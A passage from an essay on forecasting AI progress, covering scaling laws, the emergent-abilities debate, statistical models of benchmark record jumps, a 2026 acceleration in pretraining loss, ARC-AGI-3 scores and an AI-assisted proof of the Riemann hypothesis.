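DeepMind refined this in 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a formula with two inputs, the number of weights in the network (N) and the number of tokens it trains on (D):

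loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99. For a model a quarter of the size trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes only slightly more compute, the formula gives 1.94. DeepMind built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

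According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Brundage's forecasts for the Atari median were far less precise. One reason is that he plotted scores against the date, while OpenAI plotted loss against computing power, which it could choose. An outsider with the same curve would still have had to guess how much computing power OpenAI would use and when.

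Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. The same report describes a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such surprises. It called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In two- and three-digit arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion weights.

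A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Most of the tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer. When the three researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that these models' accuracy was low but not zero.

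Take a task with 20 steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Suppose each new model halves the error rate per step (the figures are invented):

| Model | Accuracy per step | Average steps right, out of 20 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
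| 2 | 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 19.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 19.75 | 78% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, model 1 would almost certainly score zero and model 2 would probably complete one or two. A forecaster with only those scores would have little reason to expect 36% two models later. Given the accuracy per step, the forecaster could see the error rate halving and predict 36% exactly. Model 1's success rate can also be measured, but seeing one success would take about 27,000 attempts.

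The reply's explanation of why the curves bend is convincing, and Wei and colleagues had already raised it as a possibility. But the jump in the last column still matters to anyone using the model. A program with one broken line in 20 may not run, so someone who wants working programs gets almost nothing from model 1 and a good deal from model 4.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models did no better than guessing on some tests until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This threshold remained even with a score that gave partial credit.

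In August 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict scores for June 2022, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems that take several steps to solve, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. The error was larger on MATH, where one wrong step usually spoils the answer, as the example above would suggest. But much of the gain on MATH came from new methods. Google's Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and chose the most common of many answers.

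### The same arithmetic in a game

The corridor that Salimans and Chen used to illustrate Montezuma's Revenge follows the same formula, with p = 0.5 for random play. In both the corridor and the 20-step task, the score stays at zero for a long time.

While the score is flat, pretraining still corrects the language model after every token, so its accuracy per step can improve steadily long before it completes a 20-step task. The agent in the corridor, by contrast, may make no progress during that time, because its chance of choosing correctly stays at 50% until it first reaches the end. That is why counting rooms was informative only for agents with an exploration bonus.

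Language models face a version of the corridor problem during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, when the reward depends only on the final answer. Model 1 in the table would earn a reward about once in 27,000 attempts, and model 3 about once in eight. Reinforcement learning could therefore be nearly useless on a task with one pretrained model and work well with a slightly better one. This is a second way a smooth decline in loss can produce a sudden gain, and changing the test score would not remove that gain.

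### How often do records jump?

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first modelled world records in speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. They started there because speedrunning has a long, well-documented history of records. Its world records tend to fall by smaller and smaller amounts. Erdil and Sevilla then fitted a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, using data up to November 2021.

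The model measures improvement in log odds, ln(error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)). On this scale, cutting errors from 20% to 10% is an improvement of 0.81, and cutting them from 2% to 1% is 0.70. For the t-th improvement on a benchmark, the model is

ln(size of improvement) = α + β ln(t) + random variation

where α is higher for benchmarks that improve faster. The average β was −0.57, so the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter as large as the first.

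Erdil and Sevilla tested the model by hiding the last improvement on 254 benchmarks and predicting its size. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement. But random variation spreads the middle 95% of outcomes over a roughly 54-fold range, and about one improvement in 50 should be ten times as large as recent ones. They concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible.

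The chance of seeing a one-in-50 jump depends on how many benchmarks someone watches. A person who follows a single benchmark through ten records has about an 18% chance of seeing a jump that large. Across 1,552 improvements, there should be about 31. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect a big jump somewhere each year without being able to say which benchmark it will be on.

The model probably understates the risk of surprises. Erdil and Sevilla assumed that each benchmark follows a single trend, although they saw speedruns in which slow progress suddenly became fast. They left such breaks for later research. They also used only scores between 0% and 100%, which excludes ordinary Atari scores. For machine learning benchmarks, the model predicts the size of the next improvement but not its date.

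### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss had the best claim to being a steady trend in AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), where he also published the company's own record. The losses were measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. The first two columns below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the third shows each loss converted to a typical probability for the correct token.

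| Point on the curve | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound across tokens. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a model about 20 times as likely to predict a whole 20-token line of code correctly.

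METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the lines give a ratio between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

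Nobody would have expected this from a scaling law. Under a power law, if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by slightly less each year. For the loss to start falling seven times as fast, OpenAI must have increased computing power much faster than before, found much better methods, or both.

By AI Impacts' measure, however, the break is so far too small to count as a substantial discontinuity. Nine months at the new rate produced a decline that would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its trend, which is close to Ape-X's lead in 2017.

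The slow years before the break may be more unusual than the break itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Commenting on METR's analysis in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research and extra computing at once. This seems the most likely explanation for a large part of the break. Anthropic published its own curve in December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

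Some of the break could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI acknowledges the sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures account for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress.

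### Loss and ability can move separately

Even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed much of the rise in scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

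A break in the loss can also occur without one in benchmark scores. Techkoll reports that two indexes that combine many benchmarks show no break in early 2026 to match the one in the loss. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that progress on this has been uneven.

The indexes have also had breaks in trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows five attempts at writing working code, with no outside tools. That format may be a poor match for what the new training rewards. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length used to double every seven months and, among recent models,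 doubles about every three and a half months. Someone who extended the old trend for two years would have expected an 11-fold increase, while the newer rate gives more than a hundredfold.

These breaks are changes in the speed of progress, so the forecast error builds up gradually. A year after progress doubles in speed, the score is only one year ahead of the old trend. A forecaster who checks every few months can correct for that, whereas someone who forecast MATH scores in 2021 had no chance to adjust before the score reached four times its expected value.

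Linking a level of loss to a particular ability is harder. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That claim is hard to verify, but Pachocki's forecast shows the difficulty. At the new rate, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 in about five or six months, rather than the roughly three years it would take at the old rate. Anyone can check that part of the forecast, but "further transformative capabilities" is much harder to check because it doesn't specify any. This also matters for policy, because Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits to loss, and a limit is useful only if people have some idea of what models could do beyond it.

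### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest recent equivalent of a hard-exploration game. It puts an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games without explaining the rules or the goal. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading language models scored under 1%.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% | none |
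| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores are from *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the November score of 100%, and Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for November in a separate review of the model.

Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, a rise this fast would have looked extremely unlikely. Going from 1% to 62.7% is a gain of about 5.1 in log odds. The first improvement on a typical benchmark in their data was about 0.2, and ten typical improvements would add up to about 1.

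However, ARC-AGI-3's low starting scores were by design. A new benchmark is worth launching only if current models do badly on it, so its first scores reflect the designers' choice of puzzles more than how far away success is. Forecasters at the launch had one score and no trend, but they did have the history of the previous version, ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% on it in May 2025. Faisal reports that the winning entry in that year's contest scored 24.03% and that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Forecasters who used ARC-AGI-2 as a guide would have expected models to succeed on ARC-AGI-3 within a year or two, and should have given some chance to success within months.

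They would also have had to specify the setup. In September, the same model scored 37 points higher on the adapted setup than on the standard one, while the standard score rose by less than eight points between September and November. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup already lets a model select notes to carry forward. Brundage's 2016 forecast for Atari also didn't specify the setup.

The score also doesn't measure how far the skill extends. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic descriptions of each game, which he had long argued AI would need. But he wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected the model to have more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

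### The Riemann hypothesis

Researchers have been especially poor at predicting progress in mathematics. In the 2016 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within about 34 years, and of doing publishable mathematical research within about 43 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger survey that AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving, within 27 years (by about 2050), a long-standing problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each.

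It took three. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

If the chance of success were the same every year, the survey's 50% chance within 27 years would imply about an 8% chance within the first three. If the proof counts as a success, the forecast's squared error is roughly 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. The respondents may have put more probability on early dates, as they did for Atari, but probably not enough to change this conclusion much.

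A strict judge might not count this result, because Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude took the lead near the end. But even if no AI solves such a problem alone until 2030, the survey's forecast would still be 20 years too late. The survey asked about dozens of tasks, so it would be unfair to judge it by this question alone. The Riemann hypothesis stands out partly because the result was so spectacular.

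AI progress on famous math problems looks like progress in a hard-exploration game. The number solved stayed at zero until the first solution, so there was no trend to extend. As with the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge, easier goals along the way were more informative. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. Competition problems have known solutions and take students a few hours, so these results did not imply that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a year or so away. But the gold medals were a good reason to reconsider a forecast of 2050.

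### Where the comparison with game agents breaks down

A language model learns from human writing before its reinforcement learning begins, so it starts with partial knowledge of most tasks, whereas DQN started Montezuma's Revenge with none. This should make some jumps less likely, but it could make others more likely, since one improvement in training can enable the model to do many tasks it already had the knowledge for. The Atari record can't show which effect is stronger, because its agents had no such knowledge.

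Researchers also tested game-playing agents on the same 57 games for years, while language models have exhausted one benchmark after another. One setup reached a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 eight months after the benchmark launched, which is too short a time to establish a trend. Loss has remained useful for longer, but labs measure it on different private samples, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable.

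The biggest difference from game-playing agents may be that language models now help build their successors. Agent57, for example, was not used to design MEME. If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement can make the next one come sooner, and a trend fitted to earlier years will tend to underestimate later progress.

The evidence that this is already happening is suggestive but incomplete. METR examined Anthropic's research in October 2026 and estimated that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast in a year, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment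 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains.

Anthropic's speedup may have a more ordinary cause than AI assistance. In a comment on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have been the cause. The usual explanation for that change is large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. This explanation and AI assistance fit the scores so far about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2027. If each lab sped up once by adopting reinforcement learning at scale, there is no reason to expect another doubling soon, whereas progress could keep accelerating if AI assistance is the cause.
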